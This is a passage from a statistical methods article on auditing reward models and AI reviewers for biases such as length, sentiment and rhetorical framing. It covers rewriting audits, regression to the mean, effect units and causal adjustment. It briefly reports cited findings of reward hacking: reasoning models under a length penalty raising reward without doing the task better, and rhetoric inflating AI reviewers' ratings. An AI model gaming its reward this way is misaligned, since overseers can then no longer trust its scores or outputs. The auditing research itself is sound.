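contains each $b(x)$ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel. Suppose that $y_1$ scores 2.0 under the first prompt and 1.6 under the second, and $y_2$ scores 1.8 and 1.7. Both responses score higher under the first prompt, but $y_1$ wins there and $y_2$ wins under the second. The researchers found a bonus of this kind for responses scored under their own prompt. They point out that it matters for GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt, because a chat model trained this way would learn to tailor its answers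 to the demographic detail.

Most of the evidence on length concerns developers applying the same correction to every prompt. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2026 work by Yuan and colleagues in which an always-on length penalty caused reward hacking when training reasoning models, meaning that the models raised their reward without doing the task better. That result is a reason for caution about uniform penalties, but it doesn't identify the prompts on which longer answers deserve a higher score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes its own correction, mentions among its limitations that people's preferences may not be fully independent of length. People often rate thorough answers higher in summarisation and open-ended question answering, and some users ask for long answers. A positive effect of length may be correct on those prompts. From the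 ATE alone, an auditor can't tell whether a reward model rewards length where users want it or where they don't.

The method of Liu and colleagues partly accounts for differences between prompts. It chooses which attributes to correct separately for each new dataset, so if the scores in a dataset depend more on length than on confidence, it prioritizes length. The dataset is therefore the group, and requests for an essay and requests for a date within the same dataset would still get the same edit.

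Raw associations can mislead more than an average of effects, because pooling data from different prompts can reverse their sign. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines scores taken from attention heads, which are components of a language model. The researchers had predicted that the scores would track response length, and across all their data the correlation was −0.758. However, some of their prompts produced far longer responses than others, and when they held the prompt constant, the correlation reversed. The negative correlation came from differences between the prompts, which alone accounted for 63.5% of the variance in scores. Comparing two rewrites avoids this problem because both answer the same prompt, but averaging such comparisons can still cancel out effects of opposite sign.

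### Choosing groups before seeing the scores

An auditor can divide responses in thousands of ways, and some divisions will show a difference in the effect by chance. With nine groups there are 36 pairs to compare. Even if the effect is the same in all nine, testing each pair at the 5% level will flag 1.8 pairs on average. The best protection is to write down a few groups, with a reason for each, before scoring anything. For length, the groups could be prompts that request detail, brevity or neither. An auditor without such reasons can look for differences in half of the data and test them on the other half, as Egami and colleagues recommend for codebooks.

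The group labels should depend only on things the rewrite doesn't change. Auditors can group by the kind of prompt because rewriting a response doesn't change its prompt. "Detailed answers" would be a poor group for a length audit, since lengthening a terse answer may move it into the group. If auditors have to group by a feature of the response, they should label the original and give all of its rewrites the same label.

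Finding out whether an effect differs between groups of prompts requires comparing the groups directly. Suppose that length adds 0.30 points on technical prompts and 0.20 on casual ones, each with a standard error of 0.14. Only the first effect is significant at the 5% level, but that doesn't show that length matters only on technical prompts. The difference between the effects is 0.10, with a standard error of $0.14\sqrt{2} \approx 0.20$, so the data give almost no reason to think that the effects differ.

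### How many rewritten pairs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the score difference from one rewritten pair to the next, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between two conditional effects that the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

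pairs. The factor of 2 is there because both conditional effects are uncertain. Xu and colleagues give about 1.5 as the spread in their study of AI judges. With $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, the formula gives 393 pairs per group, or 786 in total. Detecting an ATE of 0.3 would take only about 196 pairs. Detecting a gap between two equal groups therefore takes four times as many pairs as detecting an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the gap is only half as large as the average effect.

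The effect of a note reporting bad peer reviews ranged from −1.03 to −2.46 across the nine benchmarks in that study, and 18 pairs per benchmark would usually be enough to detect a gap that wide. With 500 questions per benchmark, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.27. They advise against interpreting differences below 0.15, but the 5% significance threshold for comparing two separate benchmarks is about 0.19, so their cutoff is slightly too low.

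Detecting the same gap of 0.3 takes more pairs when one group is rare. If the auditor samples at random and only 10% of the responses belong to one group, it takes about 2,180 pairs, 218 of them from the rare group. Sampling the two groups equally takes fewer pairs, and the auditor can then weight the groups by their true shares when computing the ATE. Ten answers to each of 40 prompts carry less information than single answers to 400 prompts, because the effect tends to be similar across answers to the same prompt. Averaging over several rewrites of each response reduces $\sigma$, but only the part of it that comes from the rewriter.

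### AI reviewers and the framing of papers

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that conditional effects can be informative or misleading depending on the grouping. The researchers tested language models that review scientific papers and give each an overall rating. These are AI judges rather than reward models, but the study is designed as a rewriting audit. It used 120 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six ranges of human rating. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, each rewrote every paper to strengthen and, separately, to weaken each of six rhetorical features, which made 2,880 rewrites. Five AI reviewers then rated the originals and the rewrites under both a standard prompt and a strict one that told them not to reward presentation for its own sake.

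The rewriters had instructions to keep the methods, reported values and findings. Automated checks covered only structural parts such as citations, labels and code, so the claim that the science stayed the same depends largely on the rewriters having followed those instructions. The table below gives the average changes from the original rating across both rewriters, both prompts and all five reviewers. Its last column is the first number minus the second.

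| Feature | Strengthened | Weakened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Technical and formal expression | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

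The first three features matter most. For each, the strengthened version scored higher than the weakened one for more than 100 of the 120 papers. The researchers count a rating of 6 or higher as a weak accept, and the share of such ratings differed between the two versions by 13, 12 and 9 percentage points.

The reviewers differed in ways these averages don't show. When GPT-5.5 strengthened the emphasis on evidence, ratings under the standard prompt rose by 0.08 on average, but Qwen 3.5 Flash raised its ratings by 0.36 and Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its ratings by 0.31. Sonnet 5 lowered its ratings even more, by 0.44, when GPT-5.5 weakened the emphasis. It therefore favored stronger emphasis over weaker, as the other reviewers did, but generally rated rewritten papers lower.

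Li and colleagues grouped the papers by human rating and found no consistent trend in how much confident framing raised the models' ratings. Opus 4.8's strengthened versions, averaged over the six features, raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's ratings by 0.47 for papers that people had rated 1 to 3, by 0.40 for those rated 4 to 5 and by 0.18 for those rated 6 to 7. The same rewrites raised GPT-5 mini's ratings by 0.25, 0.32 and 0.42 respectively. The highest range contained only three papers, too few to draw conclusions from.

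The ratings ranked papers similarly under the standard and strict prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.862, but the changes caused by rewriting had a rank correlation of only 0.081. A paper that gained from rewriting under one prompt was therefore barely more likely than others to gain under the other. The simpler explanation is noise, since most combinations of reviewer and prompt produced only one review per paper, but the strict prompt may change which papers benefit. If most of the variation in these changes between papers is noise, no grouping of papers would explain much of it.

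### The reviewer's starting score

Grouping the papers by the AI reviewer's rating of the original produced a much stronger pattern. The table shows the average changes under the standard prompt for emphasis on evidence, which matters most, and vocabulary, which matters least. A paper can appear in several rows because the five reviewers rated it differently.

| Reviewer's rating of the original | Papers | Evidence strengthened | Evidence weakened | Difference | Vocabulary more complex | Vocabulary simpler |
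|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20 | +1.050 | +0.775 | 0.275 | +0.779 | +0.758 |
| 4 to 5 | 78 | +0.205 | −0.170 | 0.375 | +0.110 | +0.009 |
| 6 to 7 | 114 | +0.414 | −0.111 | 0.525 | +0.150 | +0.209 |
| 8 to 10 | 104 | −0.187 | −0.671 | 0.484 | −0.262 | −0.329 |

Strengthening the evidence seems to help low-rated papers by 1.05 points and hurt high-rated papers by 0.19. An author might conclude that they should emphasize the evidence more in a weak paper and leave it unchanged in a strong one.

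Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern without any such difference in effects. An AI reviewer's rating of a paper varies from one review to the next. A paper that received a 9 is more likely than others to have had a lucky review, so a second review of the same text would probably be lower. Let $\mu$ be the average rating and $\rho$ the share of the variance in ratings that is stable from review to review. If the luck in the two reviews is independent and the relationship is roughly linear, the expected change for a paper that started at $s$ is

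$$\mathbb{E}[S' - S \mid S = s] = -(1-\rho)(s - \mu),$$

where $S$ is the first rating and $S'$ the second. With a mean of 6 and 70% of the variance stable, a paper that started at 9 should fall by $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ after any rewrite, even one that changes nothing of importance. A paper that started at 3 should rise by 0.9.

The vocabulary rewrites fit this account. Their average effect is close to zero, but ratings rose by nearly 0.8 for the lowest group and fell by about 0.3 for the highest, whether the vocabulary became simpler or more complex. Most of the gain of 1.05 therefore seems to come from the second review rather than from the emphasis on evidence.

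The five reviewers provide another check because their average ratings differ widely. An 8 is ordinary from one reviewer and exceptional from another, so if regression to the mean is at work, an 8 should fall further when it comes from a reviewer with a low average. The next table covers papers that a reviewer rated 8 or higher under the standard prompt, though all of these ratings were exactly 8. The observed change is the average over GPT-5.5's six strengthened versions, and the last column applies the formula with an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.7.

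| Reviewer | Average rating of the originals | Observed change | Change from regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | −0.43 | −0.34 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | −0.76 | −0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | −1.00 | −0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | −0.83 | −0.84 |

The last two rows are based on very few papers, and nobody estimated the 0.7 from these data. Still, the fall grows as the reviewer's average drops, much as the formula predicts. We would not expect this if the fall occurred because strong papers are harder to improve.

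Li and colleagues write that the pattern may partly reflect regression to the mean and the limits of the rating scale, and they warn against using it to estimate how a paper's quality changes the effect of rewriting. But in their summary of findings they write that sensitivity to rewriting "varies with the AI reviewer's initial score", which a reader could easily take as a claim about effects.

Grouping papers by human rating is safer than grouping them by the AI reviewer's rating, because the human reviewers' random errors are separate from the AI reviewer's, so a high human rating doesn't make a lucky AI review more likely. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 strengthened all six features at once, the average change in rating went from +1.42 for papers the AI reviewer had rated 1 to 3 to −0.88 for those it had rated 8 to 10. When the papers were grouped by human rating, the same rewrites changed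 the ratings by +0.28, +0.23, +0.10 and +0.20.

The comparison between opposite rewrites of one paper removes most of the problem even within groups based on the starting score. Both rewrites received new reviews, so the luck in the original's review affects neither of them. Suppose that the strengthened version truly changes the rating by $d_+$, the weakened one by $d_-$, and that rewriting of any kind adds an artifact $e$. The expected changes from the original are

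$$-(1-\rho)(s-\mu) + e + d_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(1-\rho)(s-\mu) + e + d_-,$$

and their difference is $d_+ - d_-$. In the table by starting score, the difference for evidence is positive in every row, from 0.275 to 0.525. Strengthening the evidence therefore raises the rating relative to weakening it, both for papers that started low and for papers that started high.

Regression to the mean still affects the difference, though less. Some of the papers rated 1 to 3 were average papers with unlucky reviews, so each row mixes papers of different quality, and the rows look more alike than truly weak and truly strong papers would. Ratings near the end of the scale also have less room to move. For assertiveness about novelty, the difference is −0.03 in the lowest row and +0.53 in the highest, but the lowest row contains only 20 papers, so the gap needs another study before anyone relies on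 it.

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so its scores don't vary by chance between ratings. Grouping answers by starting score can still cause regression to the mean, because the rewriter replaces some features of the text. If an answer scored unusually high partly because of its neat formatting, and the rewriter gives every answer similar formatting, the rewrite will tend to score lower whatever happens to the target attribute. An auditor can prevent this by comparing two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the original with a rewrite. With an AI judge, the auditor can also have the judge rate each original twice, use the first rating to form the groups and measure changes from the second. In the example with a mean of 6, the papers that first scored 9 would average 8.1 on the second rating, and the fall of 0.9 would no longer count as an effect of rewriting.

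### Carrying an effect to another body of text

When effects depend on content, an effect estimated on film reviews can't be assumed to hold for legal advice. If a few groups capture the differences, the auditor can estimate $\tau(g)$ once for each group, then average the estimates using each group's share of the new collection in place of $p_g$. *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, which Lin and colleagues used to transfer effects from Reddit to Gab, weights each text individually instead of using explicit groups.

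Let $P_R$ be the distribution of texts in the source, where the researcher has measured responses, and $P_T$ their distribution in the target. Each source text $y_i$ gets the weight

$$w(y_i) = \frac{P_T(y_i)}{P_R(y_i)},$$

so texts that are typical of the target count for more. The weighted average of the responses to the source texts then estimates the average response to target texts. Doing this separately for texts with and without the attribute, and subtracting, gives the natural effect in the target.

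Nobody knows the probability of a whole text, so Lin and colleagues estimate the ratio in two ways. One is to train a classifier to predict whether a text comes from the source or the target. If $p$ is its predicted probability of the target, and the collections contain $n_R$ and $n_T$ texts, the weight is

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{n_R}{n_T}.$$

If the two collections are the same size, a source text has a weight of 4 when the classifier gives it an 80% chance of coming from the target, and 0.25 when that chance is 20%. The other way to compute the weight is to describe each collection to GPT-3 in a prompt, such as "You are writing a positive statement", and divide the probability it assigns to the text under the target's prompt by the probability under the source's prompt.

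The method needs three assumptions. The source has to be an experiment that assigns texts to readers at random, so that readers' choices don't distort the comparison. Every text that could occur in the target must also be possible in the source. A given text has to get the same response in both settings. A reward model satisfies the first assumption because the auditor chooses what it scores, and the third as long as the auditor keeps using the same reward model. The second assumption can fail for reward models as easily as for people.

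Lin and colleagues tested the method on three datasets where they also knew the target responses. They compared it with a simple alternative, a model trained on the source that predicts responses to the target texts. The table gives the errors in the estimated average response, as fractions of the standard deviation of the target responses.

| Source and target | Prediction model | Classifier weights | Language-model weights |
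|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews: musical instruments to office supplies | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| EmoBank: mostly positive to mostly negative sentences | 0.903 | 0.832 | 0.378 |
| Hate speech: Reddit to Gab | 0.351 | 0.257 | 0.943 |

The classifier weights beat the prediction model in every test. On EmoBank, a set of sentences rated for emotion, they did so only slightly, and their estimate was still significantly different from the truth. The language-model weights did best on EmoBank and worst on hate speech, where the estimate was close to the truth but had a very wide margin of error. The Amazon test was the easiest by design, because the researchers generated the responses from the text and used the true source probabilities in place of a trained classifier. All three tests concern the average response, so they support the weights more directly than the transported effects. The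 main evidence for those effects is their agreement with direct estimates on Gab.

Large weights explain the wide margins. Suppose that a fifth of the source texts have a weight of 4 and the rest have 0.25. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but an audit of 1,000 responses is only about as precise as an equally weighted audit of 308, because $1/(0.2 \times 4^2 + 0.8 \times 0.25^2) \approx 0.308$. Weights computed from language model probabilities can be far larger than 4, because each one is a tiny probability divided by another.

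An auditor who has already rewritten each response can take the weighted average of the individual effects $\delta_i$, $\sum_i w_i \delta_i / \sum_i w_i$. This carries over an isolated effect instead of a natural one, provided the weights describe the content other than the attribute. The weights can't correct for kinds of text missing from the audit, which a chat model trained against the reward model may start to produce.

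## In what unit should the effect be stated?

An audit with rewrites gives one score difference $\delta_i$ for each response. An auditor can summarise these differences in at least four ways, and the choice can make the same effect look large or negligible.

Reber and colleagues published ArmoRM's scores for eight IMDB film reviews that GPT-4o rewrote to reverse their sentiment and then rewrote back. Comparing the two rewrites of each review gives these estimates for the effect of positive sentiment:

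| Way of stating the effect | Calculation | Eight reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | mean of $\delta_i$ | +0.0075 points |
| Standardised difference (Cohen's d) | mean of $\delta_i$ divided by a standard deviation | 0.38 |
| Mean win probability | mean of $\sigma(\delta_i)$ | 50.2% |
| Share of pairs won | share of pairs with $\delta_i > 0$ | 62.5% |

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so 0.38 looks like a real preference, while a win probability of 50.2% looks like no preference. The sigmoid turns a lead of 1 point into a win probability of 73%, but ArmoRM's scores for these reviews differ by hundredths of a point. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of reward models as filters for training data, lists ArmoRM among the models trained on ratings of single responses, not on pairs. There is no reason to expect a 1-point gap on such a scale to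 mean a 73% chance of winning, so win probability is a poor unit for ArmoRM.

### Offsets between prompts

Raw differences have a meaning only within a prompt, because preference pairs don't determine the free term $b(x)$, an offset that all the scores for one prompt share. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+) + b(x) - R(x,y^-) - b(x)\big) = -\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big).$$

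*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) extends the proof to rankings of any number of answers to one prompt. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that one should not directly compare scores for different prompts, because a suitable offset can reverse any such comparison.

The offsets cancel in a rewriting audit but not in an audit that changes the prompt. In the demographic test in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, responses sampled under prompts that described a white person gained 0.331 points when the reward model scored them under the white prompt instead of the Black one. Responses sampled under the Black prompts gained 0.153 points from the same switch. Only the difference between the two gains, 0.178, is free of offsets.

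Whether the offsets in a naive difference are meaningful is an empirical question. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if the training pairs compare poems with poems and code with code, they provide no basis for comparing a poem with code. Yet the offsets a network learns can be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled answers to 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. They then subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate answers, and selected again. This lowered the average human rating of the selected answers for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest fall was for a Skywork model trained only on pairs.

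On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, between 34% and 64% of the variance in the same models' scores was between prompts, while almost none of the variance in the human ratings was. The models' prompt offsets on that dataset mostly reflected something other than what people rated. An auditor who wants to interpret a naive difference across prompts would therefore need human ratings for those prompts to check it against.

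### Two reward models, two scales

In the *RATE* samples, FsfairX's scores lie between −7.6 and −5.1 and ArmoRM's between 0.01 and 0.19. The two models use different scales, so FsfairX's negative scores do not indicate a lower rating than ArmoRM's positive ones. Score differences are not comparable between the models either. Correcting the typos in one review raised FsfairX's score by 2.0 points, more than ten times the range of the published ArmoRM scores.

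Two models trained on pairs can also have different scales. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the loss, unlike adding a constant, so the pairs determine a scale. That scale depends on how consistent the judges were. If they chose the more detailed of two answers 90% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points. If they chose it 60% of the time, the gap is 0.4.

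Cohen's d removes the scale by dividing the mean effect by a standard deviation, but there are several standard deviations to choose from. Reber and colleagues chart effects on different reward models as Cohen's d, and the caption doesn't specify which one they used. For the eight reviews, the standard deviation of the scores within each version is about 0.020, which gives the d of 0.38 in the table. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.011, which gives 0.67. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a framework for testing how reward models handle altered inputs, uses the paired form, which divides by the standard deviation of the differences. In that form, a tiny effect has a huge d if it is nearly the same for every response.

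Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes d depend on the dataset. One of the eight reviews, a complaint about missing scenes on a DVD, scored about 0.04, while the rewrites of the others scored between 0.067 and 0.108. Leaving it out raises the mean effect only from 0.0075 to 0.0097 but halves the standard deviation, so d rises from 0.38 to 0.94.

Prompt offsets also affect d, because they add to the spread of the scores. Suppose two reward models treat answers to the same prompt identically, and an attribute's effect is half a standard deviation of the scores within a prompt. If 34% of the variance in one model's scores lies between prompts, its d is 0.41. If the share for the other model is 64%, its d is 0.30. A reader would take this for a difference in bias, although the models differ only in their prompt offsets.

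Researchers who combine or compare several reward models have tried various ways of rescaling:

- *DARC* (2026) subtracts the mean score of the candidate answers to each prompt and divides by their standard deviation. This removes the offset, but an effect of 0.1 counts as one standard deviation where the candidates barely differ and as a twentieth of one where their standard deviation is 2.
- *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores to run from its minimum to its maximum, so one extreme score can set the unit. The paper then records only which of two answers scored higher, which the rescaling cannot change.
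- *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) takes the mean and the scale from calibration data that it keeps separate from the evaluation data.

For an audit, a fixed calibration set seems best. The auditor can compute one within-prompt standard deviation for each reward model on the same reference answers and divide every attribute's effect by it. The unit of d then still depends on the reference answers, but no longer on the responses in a particular test.

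### A rare large gain and a common small loss

Suppose that an attribute raises the score by 4 points in 20% of responses and lowers it by 0.5 in the other 80%. The mean effect is $0.2 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = +0.4$, and the mean win probability is

$$0.2\,\sigma(4) + 0.8\,\sigma(-0.5) = 0.2 \times 0.982 + 0.8 \times 0.378 = 0.498.$$

The table compares this reward model with one that adds 0.4 points to every response that has the attribute.

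| Summary | +4 in 20%, −0.5 in 80% | +0.4 in all |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Share of pairs won | 20% | 100% |
| Mean win probability | 49.8% | 59.9% |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 1.8 | 0 |

The mean predicts how the average reward would change if every response gained the attribute, which matters when a chat model is learning to maximise average reward. The share of pairs won suits a system that generates both versions and keeps the higher-scoring one. Such a system would drop the attribute four times out of five. The mean win probability predicts the votes of a judge who chooses between the versions with the odds that the scores imply. That judge would choose each version almost equally often. The paired d is $0.4/1.8 = 0.22$. It is mainly useful for comparing reward models on the same responses, and it does not show that most responses lose points.

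Putting the mean effect into the sigmoid gives $\sigma(0.4) = 60\%$, which is not the mean win probability. Because the sigmoid flattens out, a gain of 4 points moves the win probability only about four times as far from 50% as a loss of 0.5 does, despite being eight times as large. The auditor has to convert each difference to a win probability first and then average.

The conversion also assumes that the reward model's odds are right. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a report on a family of open language models, reports data for checking this in one reward model. The middle column below shows how often that reward model ranked two answers in the order people preferred.

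| Score gap | Ranked correctly | Predicted by the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 95.3% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 99.3% |

This reward model was far too confident. Multiplying each gap by 0.3 before applying the sigmoid would bring all five predictions to within four percentage points of the observed rates. The same correction would raise the mean win probability in the example from 49.8% to 52.4%, moving it from below 50% to above. Later reward models may be better calibrated, but an auditor who reports win probabilities should check them against human choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step wherever an application needs probabilities. The share of pairs won doesn't need this step, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order.

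### Constant in one unit, variable in another

An effect can vary with content in one unit and be constant in another. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with data on blood-pressure drugs and strokes. Over five years without treatment, about 15 in 1,000 people in a low-risk group and 200 in 1,000 in a higher-risk group had a stroke. The drugs multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so the relative effect was constant, but in absolute terms they prevented 6 strokes per 1,000 people in the low-risk group and 80 per 1,000 in the other.

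An attribute that adds 0.5 points to every response has a constant effect in points but not in the probability of beating a rival answer. If a response was level with its rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%. If it was already 4 points ahead, the chance rises from 98.2% to 98.9%. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on superficial cues, therefore neutralises the formatting or tone of a preferred response and records both how much its lead over the rejected response changes and whether the lead becomes negative. A change of 0.5 points can reverse only comparisons with a lead smaller than that.

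Cohen's d can vary in the same way. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 for technical responses and 2.5 for casual ones. The constant effect of 0.5 points is then a d of 0.5 for technical responses and 0.2 for casual ones. If the two kinds are equally common and their average scores differ by 4 points, the d for all responses together is 0.18, lower than in either group. The raw difference, the mean win probability and the share of pairs won don't have this problem, because the value for all responses is always the average of the group values, weighted by the groups' shares.

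*On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022) argues against choosing a measure for its statistical properties. This applies to choosing a unit because it makes the effect look constant, even though a constant effect is easier to carry over to new texts. An auditor who finds that an effect differs between technical and casual responses should name the unit in which it differs and check whether it also differs in points.

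### Intervals and spread

The two versions of a response usually have similar scores, so a confidence interval should be computed from the differences between them. The standard error of the mean effect is $s_\delta/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_\delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. For the eight film reviews, this gives a 95% interval from −0.002 to +0.017, using the t distribution because the sample is small. Treating the positive and negative versions as unrelated groups would give −0.014 to +0.029, which is more than twice as wide. Both intervals include zero, so we can't tell from eight reviews whether ArmoRM rewards positive sentiment.

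With 400 pairs from the example with the rare large gain, the expected intervals are:

- mean difference: +0.22 to +0.58
- share of pairs won: 16% to 24%
- mean win probability: 47.5% to 52.2%

In the same data, the mean is clearly above zero and the share of wins is clearly below half. An auditor could support either conclusion about the attribute by choosing which of the two intervals to report.

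Small samples are also unreliable when large effects are rare. Ten pairs have an 11% chance of including none of the responses that gain 4 points. The auditor would then see ten losses of 0.5 and report a negative effect with a standard error of zero. Reber and colleagues used confidence intervals based on the normal distribution because their samples were large, but such intervals would be misleading with ten pairs.

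If the audit has several answers per prompt, the auditor can bootstrap by resampling whole prompts many times and taking the interval from the resulting estimates. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do this and repeat the selection of responses in every resample. An audit that reports d should also recompute the standard deviation each time, because it is an estimate too. To compare two reward models, the auditor can use the same resampled prompts for both and take the difference between their effects in each resample.

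An interval describes uncertainty about the average effect and narrows with more data. The spread of effects across responses doesn't narrow, so it needs its own figures. The demographic audit in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports the mean difference, the mean absolute difference and how often the reward model favoured one side. In the example with the rare large gain, the mean absolute difference is 1.2 points, three times the mean, which shows that gains and losses are cancelling. For the reward model that always adds 0.4, both are 0.4.

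Some of the spread comes from the rewriter. An auditor can rewrite the same responses a second time and see which differences recur. If a response gains 4 points in the first rewrite and nothing in the second, the gain probably came from that rewrite rather than the attribute.

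## What can be estimated from labelled responses without rewriting?

Developers of a reward model usually already have thousands of scored responses, and labelling which ones contain bullet points is easy. An auditor can compare responses that have an attribute with similar ones that lack it, without rewriting any. Social scientists often have to rely on this kind of comparison because they can't observe the same complaint sent both politely and rudely.

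### Comparing like with like

In the example of 100 technical and casual responses, the naive difference for bullet points was 1.30, but the ATE was 0.25. An auditor who labels each response as technical or casual can find the ATE without a rewriter. Responses with bullets score 1.0 higher than those without among the technical responses, and 0.5 lower among the casual ones. The two kinds are equally common, so the average difference is +0.25.

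In general, with $V$ again standing for the prompt and the rest of the response, let $m(w,v)$ be the average score of responses with $W = w$ and $V = v$. The ATE is then

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[m(1,V) - m(0,V)\big].$$

This works under two conditions:

- **No unmeasured confounding.** $V$ has to include every feature that affects the score and occurs more often with the attribute than without it. In the invented audit where sloppy typing cost 2 points and short answers had more of it, an auditor who adjusted for topic but not for typing would still report a length effect of 0.6.
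- **Overlap.** The share $g(v)$ of responses with content $v$ that have the attribute must lie strictly between 0 and 1. If all the technical responses had bullets, the data could not show what bullets add to a technical response.

A reply to an email may depend on the sender's reputation, even if the email doesn't mention it. A reward model's score, by contrast, depends only on the prompt and the response, so an auditor who adjusts for the full text of both omits no confounders. But this adjustment violates the overlap condition.

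### The text gives the attribute away

The text of a response determines whether it contains bullets. If the auditor adjusts for the whole text, the probability that a response has bullets is therefore always 0 or 1. This violates overlap, because no responses with the same text differ in whether they have bullets. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call the violation apparent because the whole text contains more than the auditor needs to adjust for.

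One approach divides a text into three parts, which depend on the attribute alone, on other properties alone, and on both. In a polite complaint, "please" might depend on politeness alone, the name of the faulty product on other properties alone, and the way the writer describes the fault on both. Only the last two parts can confound the comparison. Without the "please", a reader can't always tell whether the complaint was polite, so overlap can hold again. The estimand is the effect of the attribute on texts that have it, with the last two parts held fixed, which makes it a kind of ATT.

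Nobody can actually cut a text into these parts. Gui and Veitch prove that it is enough to adjust for two numbers, the expected outcome of the text with the attribute and its expected outcome without. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a language model, DistilBERT, to predict the outcome from the text, with separate outputs for texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it. The separate outputs stop the model from ignoring the attribute. A further output predicts the attribute itself, which discourages the model from discarding information about confounders. Each text gets its predictions, $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$, from a model that did not train on it.
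2. Estimate the probability $\hat g$ that a text has the attribute from $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$ alone. With only two inputs, simple methods do this well.
3. Combine the estimates, where $n_1$ is the number of texts with the attribute:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}\big(R_i - \hat m_{0,i}\big) - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}\frac{\hat g_i}{1-\hat g_i}\big(R_i - \hat m_{0,i}\big).$$

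The first sum measures how far the outcomes of texts with the attribute exceed the outcomes predicted for them without it. The second sum corrects those predictions using texts without the attribute, whose actual outcomes are known, and gives more weight to those that resemble texts with the attribute.

The correction makes the estimate less sensitive to poor predictions, because the estimate's error then depends on the product of the errors in $\hat m_0$ and $\hat g$. The typical error in the predicted outcomes has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ with the correction and faster than $n^{-1/2}$ without it. For 10,000 texts, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01.

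Gui and Veitch tested their method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The attribute was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars. They simulated the outcome, so they knew the true effect. They made the outcome depend on whether the product was a CD, which was also related to the rating. They compared their method with a simpler one, adapted from Pryzant and colleagues, that averages $\hat m_1 - \hat m_0$ over the texts with the attribute.

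| Noise | Confounding | True effect | Average error, predictions only | Average error, with correction | How often the corrected 95% interval held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 57% |
| Low | High | 1 | 0.376 | 0.059 | 84% |
| Low | Low | 0 | 0.076 | 0.114 | 57% |
| Low | High | 0 | 0.326 | 0.074 | 79% |
| High | Low | 1 | 0.563 | 0.088 | 87% |
| High | High | 1 | 0.548 | 0.049 | 80% |
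| High | Low | 0 | 0.502 | 0.002 | 77% |
| High | High | 0 | 0.498 | 0.089 | 81% |

The correction reduced the error in seven of the eight settings. Its intervals were still too narrow, but the simpler method's intervals contained the true value at most 2% of the time.

Among real complaints to a US financial regulator, polite ones were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a reply within 15 days. After the adjustment, they were 20 points more likely (interval 17 to 23). The researchers note that the adjusted result matches intuition. That is a weak check, but the reversal shows how much the adjustment can matter.

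Reward models fit the theory less well than people do. The proof assumes that wording determined by the attribute alone affects the outcome only by signalling that the attribute is present. A reward model that scores one style of bullet higher than another would violate this assumption. The guarantee for the intervals also requires outcomes to vary even when the text is fixed, but a reward model always gives the same text the same score.

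### Averaging over the rest of the text

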